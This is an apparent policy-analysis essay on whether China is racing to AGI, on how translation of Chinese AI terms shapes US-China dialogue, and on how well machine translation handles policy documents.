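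In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the plan's 2030 goal reflected normal industrial growth rather than a bid for supremacy. Lovely converted its revenue target of 1 trillion yuan to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars and compared that with a market forecast for 2030, which put China's AI industry at $155 billion and America's at $224 billion. This comparison understates how ambitious the goal was in 2017. Caixin cited an estimate that the industry was then worth 15.2 billion yuan, so the drafters wanted it to grow about 66-fold in 13 years. Revenue is also a poor measure of how capable anyone wants the technology to be.

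### A "Manhattan Project-like" program

Lovely was responding to the USCC's annual report, published the same day, November 19, 2024. The commissioners' top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating so that the project received national priority. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

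One of them, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir. He told Reuters, for its story on the proposal, that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Lovely searched the report's 793 pages for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending the American program.

The report's chapter on technology supports Lovely's claim. The commission's staff describe Chinese efforts in chips, cloud computing, generative AI, data, talent and weapons, and say the United States leads in models, advanced chips and total computing power. They describe a country trying to catch up in AI generally, which isn't the same as racing to AGI. Lovely's post is wrong that the report has 344 endnotes, since the technology chapter alone has more than 600.

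The commissioners received classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so the claim may have rested on secret information that isn't in the public report. Helberg didn't answer Lovely's request for comment.

### Mistranslation, neglect or neither?

Mistranslation can't explain the USCC's call for a race. The commission used the weaker reading of China's 2030 goal, "a leader," while Lovely quoted DigiChina's stronger reading, "the world's primary AI innovation center," and saw no evidence of a race. If the wording had determined their conclusions, their positions should have been reversed.

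Neglect of Chinese sources explains a little more. The USCC's staff did use them, including speeches by Xi, ministry documents and articles from the military press. The commission also had CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, expert testimony on Chinese AI investment and institutions from a February 2024 hearing that Helberg co-chaired. But the chapter's short history of Chinese AI policy goes from the 2017 plan to the shock of ChatGPT and then to the "AI+" program of March 2024, skipping the Politburo's April 2023 instruction to take general AI seriously. That instruction was probably the best official sentence to quote in Helberg's favor. Quoting it would have required the commission to address the ambiguity of the Chinese term.

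The staff also overstated the burden of Chinese censorship. They wrote that the regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that a model should refuse. The minimums in China's testing standard are 2,000 and 500. The larger numbers may describe what some companies prepared, but the chapter presents them as requirements. This error makes China look like a weaker competitor, so it can't have come from a wish to exaggerate the race.

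The commissioners' own explanation does not rely on Chinese documents. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the program, told Axios in February 2025 that he had advised his colleagues to assume "we are going to be surprised at how advanced China is." He didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. He also said that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed."

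This precautionary argument has some merit. If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive advantage, a government that waited for proof of a rival's program might wait too long. But the argument would justify the same program whatever the Chinese had written, and it applies to almost any technology that could matter in a war. The commission made a similar case for quantum computing in its next report, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The argument also leaves out how China would respond if it learned that the United States had started a race.

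Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* offers another explanation that doesn't involve translation. It traces the idea of a race to technology companies and investors, who promoted it in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, cited the danger of Chinese "global dominance" in an essay opposing safety regulation.

### The case that only one side is racing

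The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who doubts that Beijing is trying to build AGI. In his own 2025 paper, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the US-China race began as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI competition in the stronger terms. Many who do describe it that way profit from the investment and light regulation that follow. He thinks the real race is among companies based mainly in the United States, a conclusion he also put in the headline of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*.

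The point about profit is a good reason to check what American executives say about China, but it doesn't show what Beijing wants, because a company can benefit from a true claim. The argument therefore depends on his reading of Chinese policy, and the translation of the disputed term affects that reading.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, took a similar view in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), written for an April House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge." He said Chinese policymakers aim to use AI across the economy, not to achieve AGI. He described China as running several other races: to make models cheaper to run, to get people to adopt them, and to put AI into robots, cars and factories. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI, but Chan considered them exceptions to the industry's main focus.

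Chan gives stronger evidence of what China is doing than of what it isn't trying to do. The testimony cites the previous month's Five-Year Plan on robotics and chips, but doesn't discuss the plan's clause on exploring general AI when describing Beijing's goals. That clause is too vague to prove Chan wrong, but a member of Congress who had seen the headlines about it might have wanted an explanation.

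In an appendix to Lovely's post, the essayist Gwern Branwen summarizes a podcast in which Steve Hsu, long a believer in China's scientific rise, described meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, and a "quiet confidence" that China could copy any American breakthrough within a few years. This account is thirdhand and predates DeepSeek's success in early 2025, but it comes from conversations in China, so it doesn't depend on anyone's translation of a policy document.

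The academic literature has drawn heavily on a few such sources. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that a race to AGI is under way but concedes that the rhetoric has moved in that direction. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cited Lovely's post and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, along with other English commentary. Those who doubt that there is a race may well be right, but five papers that cite the same two authors shouldn't count as separate findings.

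### A drive that doesn't use American words

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks English readers have been looking for the wrong words. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled," meaning interested in AGI but not yet convinced that it will change everything. Qian argues that the serious ambition is among scientists and companies, who are working toward AGI from the bottom up and presenting the work as a contribution to the state's economic goals.

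Leading American companies hope to reach AGI by automating AI research, so that each model helps build a better one (recursive self-improvement). Many of the Chinese researchers Qian quotes expect human-level intelligence to require contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng of Z.ai described building a "brain" that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet. The system predicts what its actions will do, acts, and learns from the result. An American analyst could mistake a Chinese robotics program for ordinary industrial policy when the scientists running it regard it as a step toward AGI.

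Qian's best evidence comes from work that the laboratories don't call AGI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training. The system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, reported that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, 递归自我改进. A researcher who searched Chinese announcements for that term or "AGI" would have missed both.

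Qian is less convincing on how far these ideas have reached China's top leaders. Qian argues that the 2026 Five-Year Plan echoes the scientists, for example by naming "swarm intelligence," which one of them had discussed in a speech on AGI the year before. But swarm intelligence was already a priority in the 2017 plan, when, by Qian's own account, Beijing's term for general AI could safely be read as general-purpose AI. The drafters of the 2026 plan may just have kept an existing priority.

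English readers may also have overlooked signs of Chinese military interest in AGI. On January 21, 2025, the Chinese army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025). Rong and Hu both work at the National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng designed the army's first large-scale computer war game. They ask whether commanders could let AGI fire weapons and whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. They also tell readers to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with AGI. An American newsletter mentioned the article that March, but no full English translation with commentary appeared until 2026.

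The translator notes that Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese term once and then switch to the English abbreviation "AGI," and concludes that they mean a transformative technology rather than a useful tool. This is mostly persuasive because Rong and Hu define AGI as matching human intelligence, but they also call large language models "a representative form of AGI," so using the English abbreviation doesn't guarantee a strict meaning, even here. An article in a newspaper's military forum shows only that two senior scholars were thinking about AGI, not that the army was building it. The translator found no follow-up in later Chinese military writing, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

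Better translation can't fill the largest gap in this evidence, because outsiders see very little of China's defense sector and the *People's Daily* wouldn't report a secret program. The USCC's chapter relies on a CSET study of almost 2,000 military contracts from April to November 2020, of which 119 appeared to involve AI. The largest share of those, 38 percent, was for autonomous vehicles. The study covers unclassified contracts from two years before ChatGPT, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the army has an AGI program now.

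### How *AI 2027* imagined China

The best-known forecast of a US-China race is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. *Against racing to AGI* notes that they predict the race without endorsing it. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage from the scenario in which a leading American company keeps building more capable AI because its leaders believe that otherwise "they will catastrophically lose to China."

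The Chinese side of the scenario doesn't depend on a translated declaration. In the scenario, China's leader holds back until the middle of 2026, then commits to a national push and starts to bring AI research under state control. Before that, Chinese AI development is short of government support, and the country has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. The leader's change of course was a guess about a future decision, so no existing document could have confirmed it.

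*AI 2027* is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of China in 2025, since both describe a government that hadn't committed itself to AGI. They differ over what it would do next, and correcting every English translation of 通用人工智能 wouldn't settle that. The real Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains an instruction to "explore," which is much weaker than the decision in the scenario. But that one verb doesn't refute the scenario, since leaders can change their minds between five-year plans.

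### Intent, capability and investment

Arguments about the race often mix evidence of intent with evidence of capability. Helberg's claim was about intent, but the USCC's chapter mostly documents capability and investment. Chan sometimes treats China's spending on factories and robots as a sign of what its leaders want. But a country can want AGI and lack the chips for it, or build very capable models mainly to sell cloud services.

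Translation matters most for judging intent, because the evidence is largely words. It matters much less for judging capability, since anyone can test a released model. In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. That January, at a conference at Tsinghua University, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team acknowledged that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. His remark needs no careful translation. Qian's examples are a partial exception, because foreigners have to know which Chinese terms to search for before they can find anything to test.

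Investment figures are easy to translate, apart from slips like The Diplomat's dollar sign. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that China is racing to AGI in the same way as the US. Official Chinese announcements are harder to interpret than company budgets. The USCC quotes a CSET study of Chinese-language sources, which found that most government "guidance funds," which mix state and private capital, "fail to live up to their ambitions." Someone who read only the English headlines about these funds would count a lot of money that never arrived.

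Chan does report one Chinese effort on the scale the commission had in mind and, using the commission's phrase, calls it a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make semiconductors domestically. The effort goes back decades, but Chan attributes its present urgency to American restrictions, first on Huawei and then, from October 2022, on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Domestic firms supplied 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. If Chan is right, the United States helped start this race by acting on its beliefs about what China would do with the chips.

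## Effects on international coordination

When governments that fear an AI race try to negotiate limits on it, their negotiators have some protection against bad translations, because they bring interpreters and can ask the other side what a word means. Everyone else has to rely on the readouts that each government writes separately.

### One dialogue with two names

After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The table compares the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) with the Chinese government's English text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

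| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

President Trump dislikes the term "AI" and now calls the technology "super intelligence." According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), the White House said he and President Xi had agreed to use the new name. But in the same story, both leaders' remarks at the summit use the ordinary Chinese word for AI, 人工智能. A few days later, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) still reported a Chinese spokesperson using the term "AI."

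Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any person. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, put "super intelligence" in quotation marks. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, explained that it was a new name for AI, but someone who saw only the headline could think the two countries had opened talks on AI that surpasses humans. By November, EconoTimes was spelling it as one word, as researchers do, in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

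This confusion started in English, and a Chinese translator can't easily fix it. Sputnik's 超级智能 ("superintelligence") follows the White House's wording but suggests the meaning researchers give the term, while 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") conveys Trump's meaning but hides the renaming. Sputnik also translated "by November" as 11月前 ("before November"), so its readers would have expected the next exchange in October.

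Reports disagreed about whether a US-China AI dialogue had begun. On September 21, after a round of trade talks, Euronews ran the headline *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026), while China Daily ran *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Three days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) makes this sound like the first ever, but the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024.

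Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the American and Chinese readouts of the Geneva talks on AI, which produced no joint statement. Even a perfect translation of either readout would give only one government's emphasis. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The Chinese also wanted the United Nations to lead in setting rules based on "broad consensus." The Americans used a similar phrase, "global consensus," but didn't endorse a central role for the UN and were wary of the words "rules" and "standards."

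The May 2026 agreement to restart the talks was announced in Chinese before Washington made it official. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) on May 17. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue on May 19. Geopolitechs noted at that point that the White House had not formally announced it, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese spokesperson spoke broadly of AI's development and governance.

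### Shared terms with different meanings

Readouts are too short to show whether two governments mean the same thing by a term. The 44 documents that Siddiqui and colleagues read in the original languages, 30 Chinese and 14 American, are better evidence. They chose national policies and company papers, mostly from 2023 or later, and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They marked 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI, using categories adapted from the AGORA database. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

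The researchers found strong overlap on two risks: that users know too little about a system, and that a system fails to perform as required. Overlap was weak on privacy and only moderate on robustness, which means that a system keeps working in unusual conditions. The American standards agency NIST defines robustness, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Chinese writers were using the same definition. They still recommend robustness as a topic for talks on technical standards, which seems sensible, since engineers can settle a definition by agreeing on a test.

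Some of the moderate grades conceal larger differences.

| Shared concern | In the American documents | In the Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers) | More often a tool for governing AI | More often an inherent problem; the company SenseTime lists an "interpretability risk" |
| Chemical weapons | Whether AI makes them easier to develop than the internet already does | CAICT tested for hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography |
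| Outside audits | Desirable in themselves | An option for companies that can't do the tests themselves |
| Registration of models | Depends on the computing used in training | Depends on the power to sway or mobilize the public |

American and Chinese negotiators might agree that companies in both countries will test their models for chemical risks. An American company might then check whether its model helps a novice more than a search engine would, while a Chinese company might check whether its model ever gives prohibited instructions. Both would comply, but neither would learn what it wanted from the other's results. The two delegations could also both call interpretability a priority, with the Americans expecting a tool that regulators can use and the Chinese warning that no such tool exists yet.

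The evidence on interpretability is thin, however. Siddiqui and colleagues cite only NIST for the American view, but cite regulators, ministries and companies for the Chinese view. They note that China's industry ministry also connects interpretability with governance. The collection includes 13 papers from Chinese companies but only three from American ones, and 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch. Some of the apparent differences between countries may therefore be differences between companies and government agencies. Much of the American material also comes from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

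An earlier study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), found more agreement, partly because of its search method. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by officials and prominent experts. For China, they first searched for 通用人工智能, the disputed term for general AI, and used the results to find further terms such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). They used existing English translations where they could, and Durgin translated the rest.

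The study found experts in both countries who feared an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself, or AI that escapes human control. But it looked only for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so it can't show how common these fears are. It describes its method as subjective and "not meant to be systematic." It also quotes TC260's warning about AI that deceives people or copies itself, though the committee later dropped that warning. The study is useful as a record of who had said what by 2024, and it disproves the claim that no senior Chinese scientist worried about losing control of AI.

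### Nine terms and a thousand

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue between experts, known as a "Track II" dialogue, on AI and national security. According to Brookings (2025), participants realized early that the lack of shared definitions kept them from understanding each other's views precisely.

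American and Chinese experts wrote two parallel glossaries, one from each side. According to Brookings, the purpose was to make each side's intended meanings clear. They published the first terms in August 2024. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more terms about AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

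China Daily calls the 2024 work a "shared glossary," which could make readers think the two sides had agreed on definitions. In the same article, Dong Ting of Tsinghua describes its purpose better: "It's about understanding why we define things differently." For a term like "loss of control," presenting each side's actual definition is probably more useful than writing a single definition vague enough for everyone to accept.

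American and Chinese nuclear scientists had done something similar on a much larger scale. The National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) has about 1,000 terms and drew on 20 years of joint discussions. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France presented at a 2015 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The official glossary came seven years after the scientists' version, even though the main nuclear terms had been in use for decades. AI terms change faster, and a single president can change the name of the whole field.

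The AI glossaries haven't solved the problem. In May 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, listed "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" among the narrow topics the Chinese and US governments should take up. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the AI Safety in China newsletter that reported her view, lists it alongside technical exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises.

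### Finding someone to talk to

Negotiators also need to know which foreign institution does the same work as their own. Japan's AI Safety Institute gave foreign institutes an obvious counterpart. China had no obvious counterpart in October 2024, when *Chinese AISI Counterparts* looked for government-linked bodies that did work similar to that of the British and American institutes.

Because the "institute" in "AI Safety Institute" can be either 研究所 or 研究院 in Chinese, the researchers searched for both versions on Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou. They also combined "AI safety" with five Chinese words for testing or assessment, the word for standards, and terms for international cooperation and diplomacy. They repeated the searches on government websites and checked English reports on Chinese AI governance for names they had missed.

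They found the work spread among many organizations and recommended five:

- CAICT, for testing models
- Shanghai AI Lab, for technical research, testing and international cooperation
- TC260, for standards
- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, for international cooperation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for international cooperation

Familiar names and labels were a poor guide to potential partners. The Chinese AI Safety Network sounded like a natural partner, but the researchers doubted that it mattered much in China because its website existed only in English. The Beijing Academy's test platform has a "safety and values" category that covers both help with cyberattacks and content that "maliciously slanders the CCP." Peng Cheng Lab had relevant research and a director who had warned about severe AI accidents, but the researchers considered it less suitable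 because of its military ties.

The association whose English and Chinese names differ has since begun representing China abroad, but ministries speak for China in official talks. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with support from four other agencies. One was the CAC, the censorship office that the survey, published that October, called an undesirable counterpart. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Beijing still hadn't chosen which ministries to send to the new dialogue and wanted technical rather than political discussions. The first session then took place within the trade talks.

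Chinese officials have the same trouble working out which agency in Washington can keep a promise, and perfect translations of the agencies' names wouldn't solve it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced models often lack the power to make policy, and those with the power lack the knowledge. It lists nine American agencies or offices with something to contribute, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Agency.

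### Who reads whom

Chinese readers often learn about Western AI safety arguments quickly. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology," an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. The WeChat account AI Era, which has millions of followers, summarized it in Chinese the next day. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss Amodei's essay, *AI 2027*, "Situational Awareness" or "Superintelligence Strategy." It finds the summaries credible and estimates that *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay each reached more than a million readers.

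All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, and only 18 percent did for Amodei's essay. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities." The financial news site Wall Street News translated almost the whole essay but omitted the paragraph describing the party as a threat. AI Frontiers attributes such cuts to editors' caution and their readers' interests, not government orders, because the originals are freely available in China and some sources discussed the subject openly.

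AI Frontiers concludes that dialogues between the two countries can skip the basics and move on to concrete measures. This is reasonable for technical risks. But a Chinese delegate who knew Amodei's essay only from Wall Street News would understand his fears about AI and have little idea that he also fears the Chinese government, a fear that helps explain his support for restrictions on chip exports. AI Frontiers describes 85 percent of the sources as neutral only in the sense that they took no position, so the figure isn't evidence that their readers agreed with the essays.

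In 2019, Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI into English and later worked on the study with Siddiqui, described a "language asymmetry" in which Chinese outlets were already translating and analyzing major Western developments within a day or two, while English readers missed much of what Chinese writers said about their own industry. For example, an essay based on interviews with Tencent employees reported that the company's customer data was scattered among rival departments and that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. Ding thought that ignorance of such details led Western observers to overrate Chinese AI. AI Frontiers still ranks two of the outlets he relied on, Xinzhiyuan (AI Era) and Jiqizhixin (Synced), among the best.

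The long wait for English versions of China's safety standards is a poor measure of the asymmetry, because a technical standard attracts much less interest than a famous executive's essay about the end of the world. A fair comparison would count English articles about essays by prominent Chinese scientists, which neither Ding nor AI Frontiers did. The difference in audience size is clearer, since few English newsletters on Chinese AI policy are likely to reach a million people.

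### A "cooperation organization" or a "governing body"?

China has meanwhile founded an international organization of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post on a foreign ministry briefing, reports that China ratified the agreement in November and now counts 38 founding members.

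English-language accounts describe the World AI Cooperation Organization differently. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it a "governing body," which suggests it can make rules, and describes it as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system." Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) stresses that it will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and mentions that the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Both can be right, since an organization can be independent of the UN and still endorse its principles. But a diplomat who read only one account would misjudge how the organization fits with China's demand in Geneva for a central UN role.

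The organization's stated aims are closer to "cooperation" than to "governing." According to Mchunu, the foreign ministry said it would focus on practical cooperation and building AI skills in developing countries. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years. Xinhua lists "safe" AI among the aims, but none of these accounts mentions inspections, limits on dangerous models or penalties. An American who took "governing body" literally might see the organization as a rival regulator, and someone looking for an international AI safety agency would probably be disappointed.

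### Do conflicting interests matter more than words?

A skeptic could say that translation gaps matter little, because the United States and China disagree about chips, military power and who will lead in AI, and they understand each other well on these subjects. Much of the evidence supports this. In Geneva, the two sides didn't need agreed definitions of terms to complain about each other. When Fox News asked Trump in May 2026 about joint guardrails, he said they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other." The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

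The US and Chinese governments have also reached agreements without sharing a vocabulary. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue but used different names for its subject. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of the unofficial talks to "mutual interest, not mutual trust." Those talks had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026 with only a few agreed or paired definitions.

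Negotiators may fight over the definition of a dangerous model even if they understand each other completely, because the definition can decide which country's companies have to stop work. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively into" assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using "AI security" as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange.

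Misunderstanding is likely to do the most harm after an agreement, when officials have to apply it quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The Chinese word *anquan* makes this mistake easier because it covers both accidents and attacks. If Beijing reported an "AI *anquan* incident" at a power company, translating the word as "security" would suggest a hacker, while "safety" would suggest a fault. The two governments could avoid this with a standard form on which the sender marks the suspected cause as an attack, an accident or not yet known.

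## Whether machine translation closes the gap

Language models can now translate a long policy document in hours for very little money. CSET took about 11 months to translate China's final standard on generative AI services, so faster translation could greatly shorten the wait for foreign readers. It helps less when readers don't know that a word is ambiguous or that a document is only a draft.

### A Five-Year Plan translated by Claude

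China's 15th Five-Year Plan is about 80,000 Chinese characters long, according to RealClearWorld's *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan* (2026). Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* presents it in English and Chinese, and credits the translation to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Five years earlier, Pekingnology's *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035* offered only selected passages from the draft of the previous plan, translated with the help of DeepL. The newsletter's author claimed to be only "a filter" and suggested that readers could run the whole document through such software themselves.

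Claude's version of the new plan holds up fairly well beside EUCLERA's, and is sometimes better.

| Chinese | Claude | EUCLERA | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | "general artificial intelligence" | "general AI" | Both |
| 通用大模型 | "general large models" | "general-purpose large language models" | Claude |
| 论证建设 (of giant computing clusters) | "demonstration and construction" | "feasibility studies" for construction | EUCLERA |
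| 安全治理 | "safety governance" | "security governance" | EUCLERA, in this context |
| 两个确立 | "two establishments" | Spells out both parts of the slogan, which concern Xi's position and his Thought | Claude, but few readers would understand it |

Unlike EUCLERA, Claude translates 通用 as "general" in both of the first two phrases and doesn't add "actively" or "towards" to the clause on general AI.

The third row contains a serious mistake. 论证 can mean a logical demonstration, but in planning it means examining the case for a project before going ahead. The drafters wanted officials to study whether to build the clusters. In Claude's translation, building them is already part of the plan, which would be much stronger evidence of an American-style push for AGI. Claude makes the same mistake in a later chapter on government investment.

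"Safety governance" could mislead readers in the other direction. The plan uses the phrase for applying AI to work such as disaster relief and policing, but someone searching for China's AI safety policy could easily mistake it for an example. Claude also translates 社会治安管理 (maintaining public order) as "social security management," which sounds like pensions.

Other errors can't be detected from the English alone. Claude leaves out the paragraph that introduces Part One. It also adds an "Outline of Long-Term Goals to 2035" to the opening sentence, perhaps because the previous plan included objectives for that year. Sinocism prints the Chinese alongside the translation, so a bilingual reader can catch both errors.

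### What recent tests found

Few published tests use AI policy documents, so the evidence comes from related kinds of text. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on more than 180,000 matched passages from Swiss laws, case summaries and press releases. Leading general-purpose models did best overall. Specialized translation software did very well on laws but poorly on case summaries. The passages were in Switzerland's languages and English, which are much closer to one another than Chinese is to English.

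*TransLaw* (2025) tested 13 language models on Hong Kong court judgments. Ten certified legal translators scored anonymous translations from 0 to 10 for accuracy of legal meaning, coherence and style. Human judges matter because common automatic measures count the words a translation shares with a reference version, so a translation that turned "must cooperate" into "endeavor to cooperate" would lose few points.

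The Hong Kong test measured translation from English into Chinese, but most foreign readers need the opposite. Lijie Ding of Southwest University of Political Science and Law had earlier compared ChatGPT with conventional translation engines on legal texts and found that both did better from Chinese into English. Scores for translation into Chinese may therefore understate how well the models translate into English.

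*The Paradox of Poetic Intent in Back-Translation* (2025) instead translated Chinese texts into English and back, then compared the result with the original. On a scientific abstract, the models generally handled the English well but had trouble recovering 提质增效 ("improve quality and efficiency"), a type of compressed phrase common in Chinese policy documents, when translating back into Chinese. Technical terms changed in meaning, and the same model could give different translations on different runs. Conventional tools from Google, Baidu and Sogou did better on this text, the reverse of the overall Swiss result. However, these findings come from one abstract, and most of the problems arose in translating back into Chinese, which foreign readers don't need to do.

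The most recent of these tests, *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026), used the classical novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. It sorted errors into mistranslation, overtranslation (conveying more than the original), undertranslation (conveying less) and omission. Mistranslation was the most common error for every model, though stronger models made fewer such errors. Models that reason before answering overtranslated more often and did not translate better overall. The models also tended to adapt Chinese expressions to what English readers are used to, which lost the original imagery. In a regulation, the same tendency could turn South Korea's "high-impact AI" into the more familiar "high-risk AI."

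The evidence for Korean is only indirect. *KMMMU* (2026) gave models exam questions about specifically Korean matters, in Korean and in English translation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 38 questions correctly only in Korean and two only in English. The study suggests that translation may have disrupted legal and administrative terms, or the match between the questions and the accompanying Korean images. If so, someone with a question about a Korean decree should give the model the Korean text instead of an English translation.

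None of these results shows how the best models of late 2026 compare with a professional translator on a Chinese safety standard. Companies have replaced many of the models tested in 2025, so the measured error rates are probably higher than those of current models. The mistakes in Claude's translation of the Five-Year Plan suggest that the kinds of error have changed less than the rates.

### Japan's official translation system

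Japan's government already uses machine translation for its law database. In April 2024 the Ministry of Justice gave all ministries access to a system built on a translation engine from a national research institute. The system's developers trained the engine further on the database's existing English translations of laws and adapted it to the ministry's dictionary of legal terms.

Japan's Ministry of Justice began testing AI translation software in fiscal 2019. According to the ministry's *Use of AI Translation*, the 2021 tests showed a dramatic improvement but also two persistent problems. The engine translated the same term differently within one law and supplied the wrong grammatical subject. Japanese often omits the subject of a clause, while English needs one, and in a statute the subject is usually whoever has the duty. Further training and a program that substitutes the standard terms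 fixed both problems in the 2022 trial. But in January 2025 the ministry reported that officials using the finished system had run into both again.

The ministry therefore still puts the system's drafts through its usual human review, though its *Workflow* lets it skip the outside expert for purely formal amendments, such as renumbering articles. The chair of the council of experts warned that publishing poor translations for the sake of speed would damage the whole project's credibility.

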